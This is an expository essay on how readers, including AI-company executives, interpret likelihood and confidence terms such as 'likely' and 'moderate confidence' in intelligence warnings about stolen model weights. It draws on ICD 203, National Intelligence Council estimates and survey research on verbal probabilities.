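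The reasoning was poor, whoever used it, because a state that had stolen a model could use it in secret and would have good reason to hide the theft. If only one thief in ten would release something recognisable, the laboratory is in the bottom row of the table and can infer almost nothing from the silence. A similar model would not have proved a theft either, because distillation can also produce one. US agencies found that six Chinese companies had used distillation on Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

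### What AI companies have said about their own weights

AI companies' statements after security incidents in 2026 were often unclear about weights. In April, OpenAI found a security problem involving a third-party developer tool. Abraham (2026) reported in *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool* that the company had found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. Weights are presumably part of its intellectual property, so the statement seems to cover them, but it doesn't name them.

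The word "access" can mean using a model or reaching its weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relayed a report that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. Using a model through somebody else's login is not possession, and the developer can end it by closing the account. Someone who read only the headline could easily think that outsiders had reached the weights. Anthropic was more definite about the contractors in the April key incident, saying that they had not reached any weights. That is a stronger claim than "no evidence", and it is more believable than such claims usually are, because a key for sending questions to a model does not normally open the storage where its weights are.

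Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for others, was more specific about what it knew after an intrusion in July. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company was still checking customer and partner data. It reported no evidence of tampering with public models. Tampering is the right thing to check for in a public model, since anyone can already download a copy. Copying is the greater worry for a developer with secret weights, and a thief can copy a file without changing it.

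## What "moderate confidence" means

The second sentence of the sample warning, "We have moderate confidence in this judgment", officially describes how good the agency's grounds are for the odds that "likely" gives in the first. It doesn't change those odds. US agencies have never fully agreed on what counts as good grounds, and some critics doubt that anyone can rate the grounds separately from the odds.

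### The official definitions

ODNI's directive ICD 203 defines confidence only briefly. Analysts may base their confidence in a judgment on the reasoning behind it, on how much evidence they have and how good it is, and on how well they know the subject. The directive ties "likely" to a percentage range but does not define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence, and analysts can describe their confidence without using these labels.

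It does have one strict rule about the labels. A report "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in the same sentence, which rules out "We have moderate confidence that hackers likely gained access". The sample warning omits two other things ODNI asks analysts for: an explanation of why they are uncertain, for instance because their information is old or has gaps, and, where appropriate, what would make them more or less certain.

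Fuller definitions appear in the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the disputed estimate of Tehran's nuclear program. The council brings the agencies together to write their most authoritative joint estimates, and it explained its labels roughly as follows:

- "High confidence" generally means that the information is of high quality, that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment, or both. The judgment may still be wrong.
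- "Moderate confidence" is for believable information from credible sources that falls short of the top level, because of its quality or because too little else backs it up.
- "Low confidence" generally means that the information is questionable, that it is too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or that the analysts have significant concerns about their sources.

"Moderate confidence" covers different situations. The agency may have a single trusted informant whose account no other source can confirm, or several decent reports that each show only part of what happened.

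A confidence level is also not a rough probability. The council had moderate confidence that Iran could produce enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon no earlier than late 2009, and that it was very unlikely to do so by then. A reader who took "moderate confidence" to mean a moderate chance would have badly overestimated how likely Iran was to meet that date.

Even the council went outside its three levels, giving three of its main judgments "moderate-to-high" confidence, which it had not defined. Representatives of the agencies assign the levels together while going through the draft line by line, and they may disagree. In the Iran estimate, the Energy Department and the council itself had only moderate confidence that Tehran had halted its entire nuclear weapons program. A warning to a company may not record this kind of disagreement, so a plain "moderate" could be a compromise.

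Some private firms have borrowed the council's wording. Sophos, a security company, defines moderate confidence in nearly the same words, but its definition of high confidence is stricter than the council's, requiring consistent reporting from several sources, few gaps and a low risk of deception. If "moderate" means falling short of "high", the stricter definition leaves more judgments rated moderate.

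### How the labels developed

ODNI (2024) released a redacted paper in which researchers at the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, traced the history of these labels. In the 1950s, statements of confidence were mostly about numbers. A 1953 paper on Soviet production statistics proposed restating each figure to show how much confidence it deserved, much like a margin of error. Kent's 1964 article on likelihood terms did not discuss confidence.

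Later attempts were sporadic. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using a percentage for the chance that a judgment was valid and a letter for the agency's confidence in the source material. It soon dropped the system, though this seems like a sensible way to keep the two apart. In 1984, after a contentious estimate on Soviet chemical weapons, an intelligence committee drew up a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood terms with ranges of probability, so "confidence" there meant what ICD 203 now calls likelihood.

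The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction used confidence levels without explaining them. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, consider what "high confidence" could have meant in its claim that Iraq was continuing its weapons programs. The analysts might have thought the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or they might have put the chance nearer 60% and meant that most of them agreed it was probably true. These two readings could have had very different implications for the debate about an invasion, but there was little discussion of the ambiguity at the time.

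After the invasion, searchers did not find the weapons. A 2004 law required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed "uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The first version of ICD 203, issued in June 2007, directed analysts to give their level of confidence and explain its basis, but it did not define the levels. The council's definitions covered its own reports, and other agencies wrote their own guidance.

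According to the paper that ODNI released, most agencies accepted the three levels but used different criteria for choosing between them. All of them put source quality first. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, and whether somebody might be deceiving them. These differences could easily affect a warning about weight theft. If State X's hackers are good at planting false clues, an agency that takes deception into account might have low confidence where another has moderate confidence based on the same evidence.

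By 2013 senior readers had complained so much that Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued new guidance. He defined probability as the likelihood of an event, and confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, based mainly on trust in the sources. The council's reports and the president's daily briefing now had to put the two in separate statements. In January 2015 ODNI revised ICD 203 to apply this rule to all the agencies.

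The arguments continued anyway. The council hired a contractor to help clarify what confidence levels meant, and several agencies issued new or revised guidance, some of it as late as December 2018. The paper's information ends in April 2019, so the agencies may have settled some of these disagreements since. Its researchers were dissatisfied enough to ask whether the agencies should use confidence levels at all, and they outlined four options, from better guidance to doing nothing.

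They also mentioned "what appears to be a default to 'moderate' for most products". They made this remark in passing and gave no count to support it, but it is easy to believe. An analyst who writes "high" will look foolish if the judgment is wrong, and writing "low" gives readers an excuse to stop reading. If an agency uses "moderate" for nearly everything, Developer Y learns very little from seeing it in a warning.

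### Can something be almost certain with low confidence?

People who distinguish probability from confidence usually begin with two judgments that have the same probability but different support. In an example from Friedman and Zeckhauser, one analyst gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a rigorous study shows an even race, while another says 50% because they have no reason to favour either side. Judgments with equally good support can also have different probabilities. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, and we know both equally well.

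The next premise is that the grounds matter to the person who has to decide. Jurors, for instance, should not convict someone merely because guilt seems likely, since a conviction also requires concrete evidence. If both premises are right, a decision maker needs to hear both the probability and the grounds. Treverton concludes that analysts have no reason to be vague about probabilities, even when their confidence is low.

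The arms control scholar Lewis (2008), in *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, did not think that the two were independent. Lewis objected to the Iran estimate's "low confidence that Iran probably has imported at least some weapons-usable fissile material". The argument goes roughly like this:

- Analysts arrive at a probability by weighing evidence.
- Low confidence means that the evidence is poor.
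- Poor evidence might make a claim plausible, but it cannot make it probable.
- "Probably" and "low confidence" therefore do not belong together.

The first step leaves out the prior assumptions that analysts bring to a case. A doctor can tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease before running any tests, because so few people have it. Perhaps the council already thought a country like Iran had probably bought some material, and the weak reports did little to change that view. The sentence would then be coherent, but a reader would want to know that "probably" came mostly from assumptions.

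Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, had a different complaint. Wheaton, who taught intelligence analysis, thought that a confidence level could make sense next to a stated likelihood, but the Iran estimate often left the likelihood out. It expressed "high confidence" that Iran "will not be technically capable" of making enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015, without saying how likely this was. Wheaton considered three things that confidence might mean there:

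- It might be how sure the analysts feel. This is a poor guide, because people tend to feel surer as they collect more information even when they are no more likely to be right.
- It might be another word for likelihood, but the estimate had already defined separate terms for that.
- It might resemble a margin of error. This is probably closest to what the council meant, but a margin of error needs a number or at least a likelihood term to apply to, and the sentence had neither.

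Wheaton also recalled a graduate student's thesis that compared forty years of US estimates with what happened. Statements with likelihood terms were accurate about 75% of the time, while those worded as certainties were accurate only about half the time. A confidence level may therefore be a bad substitute for a likelihood term. The sample warning at least avoids this problem by including both.

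The National Intelligence University's researchers invented two warnings that make a good test of the dispute. In the first, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow. In the second, they judge with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade. The paper that ODNI released treats the first warning as plausible and the second as nonsensical.

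The second warning does look absurd, largely because of "tomorrow". An invasion is unlikely on any given day. Suppose the chance was one in a thousand before any intelligence came in. To raise it to 95%, the bottom of the "almost certain" band, analysts would need evidence about 19,000 times more likely to appear if Sylvania were about to invade than if it were not. Analysts with evidence that strong should not have low confidence in it.

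However, the same labels could make sense for the opposite forecast. An analyst who knows nothing about Sylvania could reasonably write that it will almost certainly not invade tomorrow, and have low confidence because the forecast relies only on how rare invasions are in general. So the paper's example shows that near certainty and low confidence conflict when a claim would be surprising without good evidence, not that they always conflict.

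In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that analysts were virtually certain of its military purpose, and Hayden recalled thinking that "of course" it was part of a weapons program. But he could not find the other parts of such a program, such as a plant for reprocessing the fuel, so he gave the president that judgment only "with low confidence". Bush decided against a strike because his policy required an imminent threat, which was very hard to argue with low confidence.

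Hayden's near certainty seems to have come from asking what else a secret Syrian reactor could be for. The main disagreement is whether that reasoning should count as good grounds. Hayden was right to say "low" if grounds means intelligence about the specific case, but he could have chosen a higher level if it includes general knowledge. The official texts allow both readings, since ODNI counts analysts' understanding of the topic and the National Intelligence Council allows high confidence when the nature of the issue makes a solid judgment possible.

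Lewis seems right that the likelihood and confidence labels are not fully independent, because weak evidence can't move a judgment far from where the analyst started. But an analyst who started near the conclusion can still pair a high likelihood with low confidence. "Likely" with "moderate confidence" is coherent whether or not the labels are fully independent. Developer Y should still ask how likely the agency would have considered a break-in before it received any intelligence about this one.

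### Reliability, range and responsiveness

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the word "confidence" combines three separate things: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. They relate each to what they call second-order uncertainty, an analyst's doubt about which probability to give.

Reliability is the extent to which a judgment depends on facts about the case rather than on prior assumptions. The number of sources is only a rough guide to reliability, since one decisive source can be enough. Two agencies might both put the chance of a break-in at Developer Y at 65%. If the first would have said 10% before it saw any intelligence, its evidence must be about 17 times as likely if the break-in happened as if it did not. If the second would already have said 40%, its evidence need only be about three times as likely. Both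 can write "likely", but the second agency's warning depends much more on its general view of State X and of developers' defences.

The range of reasonable opinion is the spread of probabilities that people could defend on the available evidence. When President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95%, and Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes, whereas his own experience with the Iraq estimate had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. Better evidence often narrows this range, but not always. Climate scientists using detailed simulations can still reach quite different results because they choose different models or data.

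Responsiveness is how much the estimate could change if investigation continued. It depends on how much time and effort people are willing to spend, so the same judgment can be responsive for one reader and not for another. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more intelligence on the compound. By the following spring the CIA had run out of practical ways to get it, and waiting longer would have given bin Laden more time to notice the surveillance or leave. The evidence was still far from conclusive, but there was little reason to expect better. The reactor at al-Kibar was years away from producing material for a weapon, so the United States had time to keep looking.

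*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) argues against lowering an estimate like Developer Y's 65% just because the agency's confidence is only moderate. Its example is two urns, one with a 40% chance of producing a red marble and the other with an 80% chance. Someone who picks an urn without knowing which is which has a 60% chance of drawing red, the same as with a single urn in which 60 of 100 marbles are red. Doubt about the right probability does not by itself make the event less likely. If the agency already allowed for the weaknesses of its sources when it chose "likely", a company that subtracts something for "moderate" counts the same doubts twice.

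Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. They will often pay more to bet on an urn of 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture of the two, whichever colour wins. This would be consistent only if they thought red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the second urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this preference a mistake, and it is one when the task is to estimate the odds.

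Reliability can still matter for other reasons. In their later article, Friedman and Zeckhauser note that many people think it wrong for a government to cause harm without concrete justification, however likely the threat. The same principle might apply to a company. A 65% chance could be enough for Developer Y to change every password, but it should want firm evidence before it accuses an employee of working for State X. The national security officials in the article's experiment gave some weight to all three aspects when they judged whether to act, so the distinctions do not seem too subtle for people who make such decisions.

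### Two judgments at 65%

Responsiveness is the most useful of the three to a company that has to choose between acting now and investigating first. Suppose the agency puts the chance of a break-in at 65%, and checking the logs will take two weeks. The check has two equally likely results, and it might turn out in either of the two ways below.

| | Judgment A | Judgment B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a break-in today | 65% ("likely") | 65% ("likely") |
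| If the check points towards a break-in | 70% ("likely") | 95% ("very likely" or "almost certain") |
| If the check points away from one | 60% ("likely") | 35% ("unlikely") |

In both cases the two possible results average 65%. Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that they must, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should already have raised it, just as investors who expect a share to go up will buy it until the price reflects this. Developer Y can use this to check a briefer's claims. If a briefer says that the chance is 65% but that the logs will surely confirm the break-in, the two statements conflict, and the agency should already be giving a much higher figure.

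Cases A and B differ in how well the check can tell a real break-in from a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 companies received the same warning and 650 of them had a break-in. In case B, the check finds suspicious traces at 475 of those 650 companies and at only 25 of the other 350. Of the 500 companies with traces, 475 had a break-in, which is 95%. Of the 500 without, 175 did, which is 35%. In case A, the check finds traces at 350 of the companies with a break-in and at 150 of those without one. Its result barely changes the probability of a break-in, because it finds traces at many companies that had no break-in and misses nearly half of the real ones.

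If Developer Y would take its systems offline only when the chance of a break-in was above 50%, then in case A it would do so whatever the logs showed, and waiting for them would gain nothing. In case B, checking the logs would have an even chance of preventing an unnecessary shutdown. Whether that is worth a two-week delay depends on what the hackers, who may still be inside the systems, could do in the meantime. Old logs may also disappear during the delay if the company does not save them.

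Developer Y cannot tell from the phrase "moderate confidence" which case it is in. The official definitions describe the information the agency has now, and both judgments could rest on credible but uncorroborated reports. A rating of "high" or "low" would not settle the question either. Further investigation may do little to change an estimate because the analysts have already studied nearly everything there is to know, or because their only informant has disappeared and nobody else can help. The first estimate might deserve high confidence and the second low confidence.

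For case B, the agency could replace the second sentence of the sample warning with this one:

> We put the chance at about 65%, but we have not seen Developer Y's access logs for March, which could change our estimate to about 35% or about 95% within two weeks.

For case A, it could write:

> We put the chance at about 65%, and we do not expect anything we or Developer Y could learn in the next two weeks to change it by more than about five points.

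Neither sentence contains a confidence level, so neither breaks ICD 203's rule against combining a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An agency that does not want to give numbers could say in case B that the March logs might change "likely" to "unlikely" or "almost certain". This would not be a big change, because ODNI already asks analysts to identify what would change their uncertainty.

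The new sentences do not reveal how reliable the agency's sources are or whether its analysts disagree. The agency may have to keep the reliability of its sources secret, but it can often say what evidence is missing without exposing the evidence it has. Mentioning March gives away a little about what the agency knows, but Developer Y's security team learns which logs to save and how much they might matter.

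## How readers, including executives, understand words such as "likely"

Most people who read "likely" think of a number between about 60% and 85%. That is fairly close to the official American band of 55% to 80%, so the word in the sample warning is one of the better ones an agency could use. Readers interpret "unlikely" much less accurately. Few look at a glossary, even when it is one click away. Their interpretation also depends on how bad the event would be, what they already believe and what they want to be true.

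### The numbers people attach to the words

A much-copied chart shows the percentages that NATO officers assigned to likelihood terms. Intelligence analysts at NATO ran the survey, and Scott Barclay and colleagues printed the results in a decision-analysis handbook for the US Defense Department, according to a University of Illinois survey page. Writers often mistakenly credit the survey to Sherman Kent, as does the published summary of *If You Say Something Is "Likely"* (Mauboussin and Mauboussin, 2018). The mistake is understandable, since the chart shows Kent's ranges as shaded areas alongside the officers' answers.

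The 23 officers, who ranked from squadron leader to lieutenant general, were used to reading intelligence. They gave a percentage for each of several sentences about a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that differed only in the likelihood term. They largely agreed on "better than even", but their answers varied widely for most of the other terms. Barclay and colleagues noted that the officers knew Kent's scale and clearly were not using it. The sample is too small to show much about any single word, but later experiments have also found that readers who have access to a scale often ignore it.

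In the 1960s, Wark ran a larger survey inside the US government, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. It covered 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Wark counted a term as agreed if at least 70% of people answered within ten percentage points of the most common answer. "Likely" met this threshold, with 83% of the analysts placing it between 60% and 80%. "Possibly", "might" and "we believe" did not.

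Of the people tested so far, the policy officers are probably the most like an executive who receives a warning, because they read intelligence to make decisions. Wark reported that they consistently gave lower numbers than the analysts, but the differences were small. The most common answer for "highly likely" was 80% among policy officers and 90% among analysts, and for several terms the two groups gave the same figure. For "serious possibility", the phrase that had alarmed Kent, the policy officers' most common answer was higher than the analysts'. The policy officers were not asked about "likely" itself.

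In one question, Wark quoted a report that used no likelihood term. It said that the North Koreans had shown respect for American power and that "we do not expect them to change this basic attitude". Wark then asked readers how probable further provocations against South Korea were, and their answers ranged from about 5% to 95%. The quoted passage didn't mention provocations, so readers had to infer what it implied about them. An executive who reads that an attacker "gained access" must similarly infer whether the attacker has the company's weights.

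Surveys of the public give similar results for "likely". For their article in *Harvard Business Review*, Mauboussin and Mauboussin surveyed 1,700 members of the general public, not executives, according to the text that The Youth Times (2018) reposted. Collins notes in *How likely is "likely"?* that 90% of their answers for "likely" fell between 55% and 90%. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined older studies of this kind, including one Ruth Beyth-Marom published in 1982, into a list of 115 terms with an average of 336 ratings each.

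The biggest recent dataset comes from an online quiz by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, which more than 5,000 people took. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated the spread of the answers. The table compares these answers with two of the other surveys and with the official American bands.

| Readers | "Likely" | "Unlikely" |
|---|---|---|
| 240 analysts (Wark), about four in five answers | 60–80% | 10–30% |
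| 123 people, mostly students (University of Illinois), middle half of answers | 65–75% | 10–30% |
| 5,174 quiz takers (Thimons), middle 80% of answers | 60–85% | 5–30% |
| ICD 203 | 55–80% | 20–45% |

The quiz takers volunteered, most spoke English as their first language, and many were highly educated, so they may agree with each other more than most people would. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* also excludes answers very far from the average from its analysis.

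The main risk with "likely" is that readers will overestimate a probability near the bottom of the official band. An agency that puts the chance of a break-in at 57% can correctly write "likely", but nine in ten quiz takers would take the word to mean at least 60%, and the typical one would take it to mean 75%. "Unlikely" is a bigger problem because the official band goes up to 45%, while nine in ten quiz takers put the word at 30% or less. If the agency thought there was a 40% chance that State X had a usable copy of the weights and called this "unlikely", the typical reader would take it to mean 20%, half the agency's estimate.

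In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski found that quiz answers varied more for the British term "realistic possibility" than for any other phrase. The term officially means a probability of 40% to just under 50%. The typical answer was 60%, and the middle 80% of answers ranged from 25% to 80%.

Someone at an AI company may well paste the warning into a model and ask what it means. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven terms and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the terms in the same order as people and gave similar but somewhat higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The question didn't name a sender, so the answers reflect everyday English. Nobody could expect a model to give the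 official ICD 203 band unless it was told that ICD 203 applied.

Duan and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which a model chooses the word. They measured how often answers that a model had marked with a given term were correct, and found that the best-fitting probabilities differed substantially from the human ones. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old. Still, if a model rewrites a warning for an executive and replaces "likely" with "probably" or "possibly", the new word may not convey the odds the agency intended.

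### How much a glossary helps

The standard remedy is a table that gives each term a percentage range. David Budescu and colleagues tested one with sentences from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. One group of readers saw only the sentences, another could also consult the table, and a third saw the numbers inside the sentences. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers' best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time with the sentences alone, 19% with the table and 30% with the numbers in the sentences. In a later survey by Budescu's team, people clicked on the link to the table only about one time in eight.

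These scores are very low, even though readers could see the numbers. Part of the reason may be that the IPCC's scale defines "likely" as anything above 66%, including 99%. Many readers would not expect that, since the scale has separate terms for the higher probabilities.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale, whose bands barely overlap. Their 924 participants were members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Each read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, such as a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" keep getting worse, and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of what the writers meant. The researchers randomly gave people one of four versions:

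| What readers saw | Best estimate inside the official band | Average overlap with the official band |
|---|---|---|
| The words alone | 59% | 32% |
| A link to the table | 64% | 39% |
| A pop-up with the range when the mouse was over the word | 65% | 40% |
| The range in brackets after the word | 82% | 66% |

The overlap scores understate how well readers understand the words. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between a reader's range and the official band by the full range the two cover together. A reader who thinks "likely" means 65% to 75% is entirely inside the band but scores only 40%, because that answer covers 10 of the band's 25 points. A vaguer reader who says 60% to 90% scores 57%. For a company, it probably matters more whether a reader's best estimate falls inside the band. On that measure, scores were five points higher with the link than with the words alone, and 23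 points higher with the brackets.

Only 47% of the people given a link to the table opened it, and those who did opened it for about two of the eight sentences. Failure to open the table does not fully explain the low overlap, which averaged only 44% even among people who had opened it at least once. They may have forgotten the numbers by the next sentence, or looked up one term and guessed the others.

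*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, by David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, rescored the same answers with a measure that does not penalize precision. Agreement rose in every group, but it was still higher with the brackets. The article also describes an online experiment with 1,202 people, which used NATO's scale and an invented report on whether half of a group of civilians would survive. Participants saw only a word, only its range, or both. Showing the range improved agreement with or without the word.

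The people in that experiment who saw only words did very badly. Their median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though everyone had seen a version of NATO's scale minutes earlier. Many simply answered 50%. About one in nine gave 50%, or very nearly, as their lowest, best and highest estimates, which almost nobody did when numbers were present. The researchers suspected that these people do not connect such words with numbers at all. If so, an executive asked what "likely" means may invent a figure on the spot.

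There is some disagreement about whether to keep a word such as "likely" once a number is given. In medicine, keeping the word can do harm. Peter Knapp and colleagues found in 2016 that people overestimated a cancer treatment's side effects far more when a leaflet put "common" beside "up to 1 in 10" than when it gave only the number. The NATO experiment found no such harm. Perhaps "common" misleads more because its everyday meaning is so far from 10%. According to the review *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026), 120 patients on statins estimated the chance of a "common" side effect at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% when they were given the number instead. The everyday meaning of "likely" is much closer to its official range, so it has less power to mislead.

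Another approach is to fit the glossary to its readers. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) built scales from the way people already used the words, and readers understood these better than the official scales. The researchers concluded that analysts' own interpretations of the terms "simply do not match" the official lists. Wintle and colleagues found a better match among the public, though "unlikely" and "likely" were among the terms that matched less well. No glossary could suit everybody, and one built for analysts might not suit company lawyers.

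Professional experience makes people more consistent in how they interpret words such as "likely", but it does not eliminate inconsistency. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) ran two experiments with 481 and 624 people, among them 41 intelligence analysts. They asked for a best estimate and for upper and lower limits separately, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the others gave inconsistent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely". Most people in both groups thought that numbers were more informative than words. Most of the non-analysts also preferred numbers, while the analysts were evenly split.

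So a table at the back of a warning would help Developer Y a little if readers consulted it. Writing "likely (55–80%)" would help considerably more, but the band would still be 25 points wide, and about one best estimate in five would probably still fall outside it.

### Readers trained on accounting rules

None of these experiments tested company executives. Many executives do have practice with words of this kind, but they got it from lawyers and auditors. A company that faces a possible loss, from a lawsuit for instance, has to decide how to treat it in its accounts. The US standard on loss contingencies, ASC 450-20, sorts such losses by three terms:

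| Accounting term | Official definition | What the company generally has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Likely to occur | Record the loss, if it can reasonably estimate the amount |
| Reasonably possible | More than remote but less than likely | Disclose it in the notes to the accounts |
| Remote | The chance is slight | Usually nothing |

The standard gives no percentages. Accountants generally take "probable" to mean a higher likelihood than "more likely than not", though they differ on the exact threshold. The threshold is lower under the international standard IAS 37, where an event is "probable" if it is more likely than not. Two finance chiefs could therefore disagree about what "probable" means even before they encounter its use in intelligence reports.

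Suppose the finance chief of Developer Y reads "likely" in the sample warning. The American standard uses that word to define "probable". A finance chief who sets the threshold for "probable" at 75% would assume that the agency is at least 75% sure, when it may be only 57% sure. Someone used to the international rule may make the opposite mistake and take "likely" to mean just over half when the agency means 78%.

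"Unlikely" could cause more serious errors. If the agency correctly adds that State X is unlikely to hold a usable copy, a hurried lawyer might classify this as "remote", for which the accounting rules usually require nothing. But in ICD 203, "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, which is hard to call a slight chance, and "remote" covers only 1% to 5%. On the accounting scale, a 26% chance of possession would more naturally count as "reasonably possible".

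The accounting terms and the sample warning also describe different events. The accounting terms apply to a loss, whereas the warning applies "likely" to an intruder's access, which is several steps away from a loss that a company could estimate in dollars. An executive who reads "likely" as "probable loss" skips those steps. Readers could confuse the two vocabularies in these ways, but nobody seems to have measured how often they do. The risk is greatest where the same few people handle both vocabularies, as they may at a listed company that has to decide quickly whether to tell investors.

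### How a bad outcome changes the word

People tend to read a likelihood term as a higher probability when the event is worse. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* describes an earlier experiment on climate wording in which participants read the same phrases as higher probabilities for severe outcomes than for more neutral ones. Tact is one possible explanation. If a doctor tells a patient that she will "possibly" go deaf, she may suspect that the doctor is breaking the news gently and that the real odds are worse. She would have less reason to suspect this of a warning about a mild headache.

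Not every experiment finds this effect. In the NATO experiment, half of the readers read that half of the civilians were likely (or unlikely) to survive, and the other readers read that half were likely (or unlikely) to die. The two groups' estimates did not differ noticeably. This is a weak test of severity, though, because if half of the civilians survive, the other half die, so both versions describe the same disaster.

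Under ICD 203, an analyst who thought the event in the sample warning was almost certain would have had to write "almost certain" rather than "likely". Developer Y's executives will still be tempted to read "likely" as a polite way of saying "almost certainly", because losing the weights would be among the worst things that could happen to the company and they know that agencies hold things back.

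### What the reader already believed

Readers combine what the sender said with what they already thought about the event, so they probably take a forecaster's "good chance of snow" to mean a higher probability in January than in May. Wintle and colleagues note that even weather forecasters, who have learned to tie specific phrases to numbers, vary as much as other people when the context changes.

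Petridis and colleagues describe a study in which Catarina Belem and colleagues asked AI models to infer how sure a speaker was from the speaker's words. The models gave the same expression a higher number if they themselves believed the statement. People did this too, but much less.

Wark's survey suggests that context can have little effect on how professionals understand these terms. When Wark put some of the terms in sentences from real intelligence documents, the most common answers stayed within ten points of those for the terms alone. However, each sentence gave very little context, and Wark could not tell whether people had used their own knowledge of the countries involved.

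The direction of this distortion depends on the executive. One who has never heard of a confirmed theft of frontier weights may think the idea far-fetched and lower the number. Another who has just read that state hackers could probably get past the company's defences may raise it. In either case, the reader should distinguish what the agency meant from what the company believes after hearing it. Developer Y may have good reasons to disagree with the agency's 65%, for example if it has excellent logs that the agency never saw. But the agency presumably considered the general weakness of AI companies' security when it chose "likely", so an executive who raises the number for that reason counts the weakness twice.

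### Which way the words point

Likelihood terms also direct readers' attention, an effect the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls "directionality". In a 2025 lecture, he explained that "a chance" and "a possibility" emphasize that the event may happen, while "a doubt" emphasizes that it may not, whatever the odds.

In the best-known experiment, people considered a medical treatment. Some read that it had "some possibility" of being effective, and others read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Wintle and colleagues report that a separate group had given both phrases the same numerical probability. But almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when they read "some possibility", so people were taking the phrases partly as advice.

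Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers did the opposite. Earlier research had suggested that forecasters seem more credible when they use numbers, but Collins and Mandel reproduced this only for low-probability forecasts that turned out wrong. The effect reversed for low-probability forecasts that turned out right and disappeared for high-probability forecasts.

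Readers also agree less on the meaning of words that point away from an event. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, the best estimates for "unlikely" were much more scattered than those for "likely". For most readers, the two words are not symmetrical around 50%. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, although symmetry would require 21%. In the human averages that Petridis and colleagues used, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%. Going by those averages, a reader would give a claim a 15-point higher probability of being true if it were described as "unlikely to be false" rather than "likely to be true", although ICD 203 treats the two phrases as the same.

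"Likely gained access" suggests a break-in, so it should lead executives to think about why State X would want the weights and how it could have got in. That makes them more inclined to treat the event as real and act on it. If the agency puts the probability of possession at 26%, it could truthfully write either "State X is unlikely to have a usable copy", which sounds reassuring, or "There is some chance that State X has a usable copy", which sounds like a reason to investigate. An agency that wants to leave the decision to the company would have trouble finding a neutral word.

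### The convenient reading

Readers can interpret a vague word in the way that suits them. Budescu and colleagues found that people's interpretations of the IPCC's terms correlated with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change, and suggested motivated reasoning as one cause. But people's prior beliefs about the climate could explain the correlation without any wish to reach a particular answer. Wintle and colleagues found no correlation between political orientation and best estimates for intelligence reports. However, they asked only about left and right, which may have little to do with what a person hopes is true about Afghanistan.

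Writers also benefit from vagueness. BoffoSocko's notes on the *Harvard Business Review* article quote Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting: "vague verbiage gives you political safety". If "likely" can mean anything from 55% to 90%, a writer who uses it will seldom look badly wrong.

At Developer Y, most incentives favour reading "likely" as a low probability. Taking systems offline would cost money, telling investors could hurt the share price, and an executive who reads "likely" as "a bit more than even" can justify waiting. Some people would gain from a higher reading, such as a security chief who has spent a year asking for a bigger budget. Both can be honest, since both readings fall within the official band.

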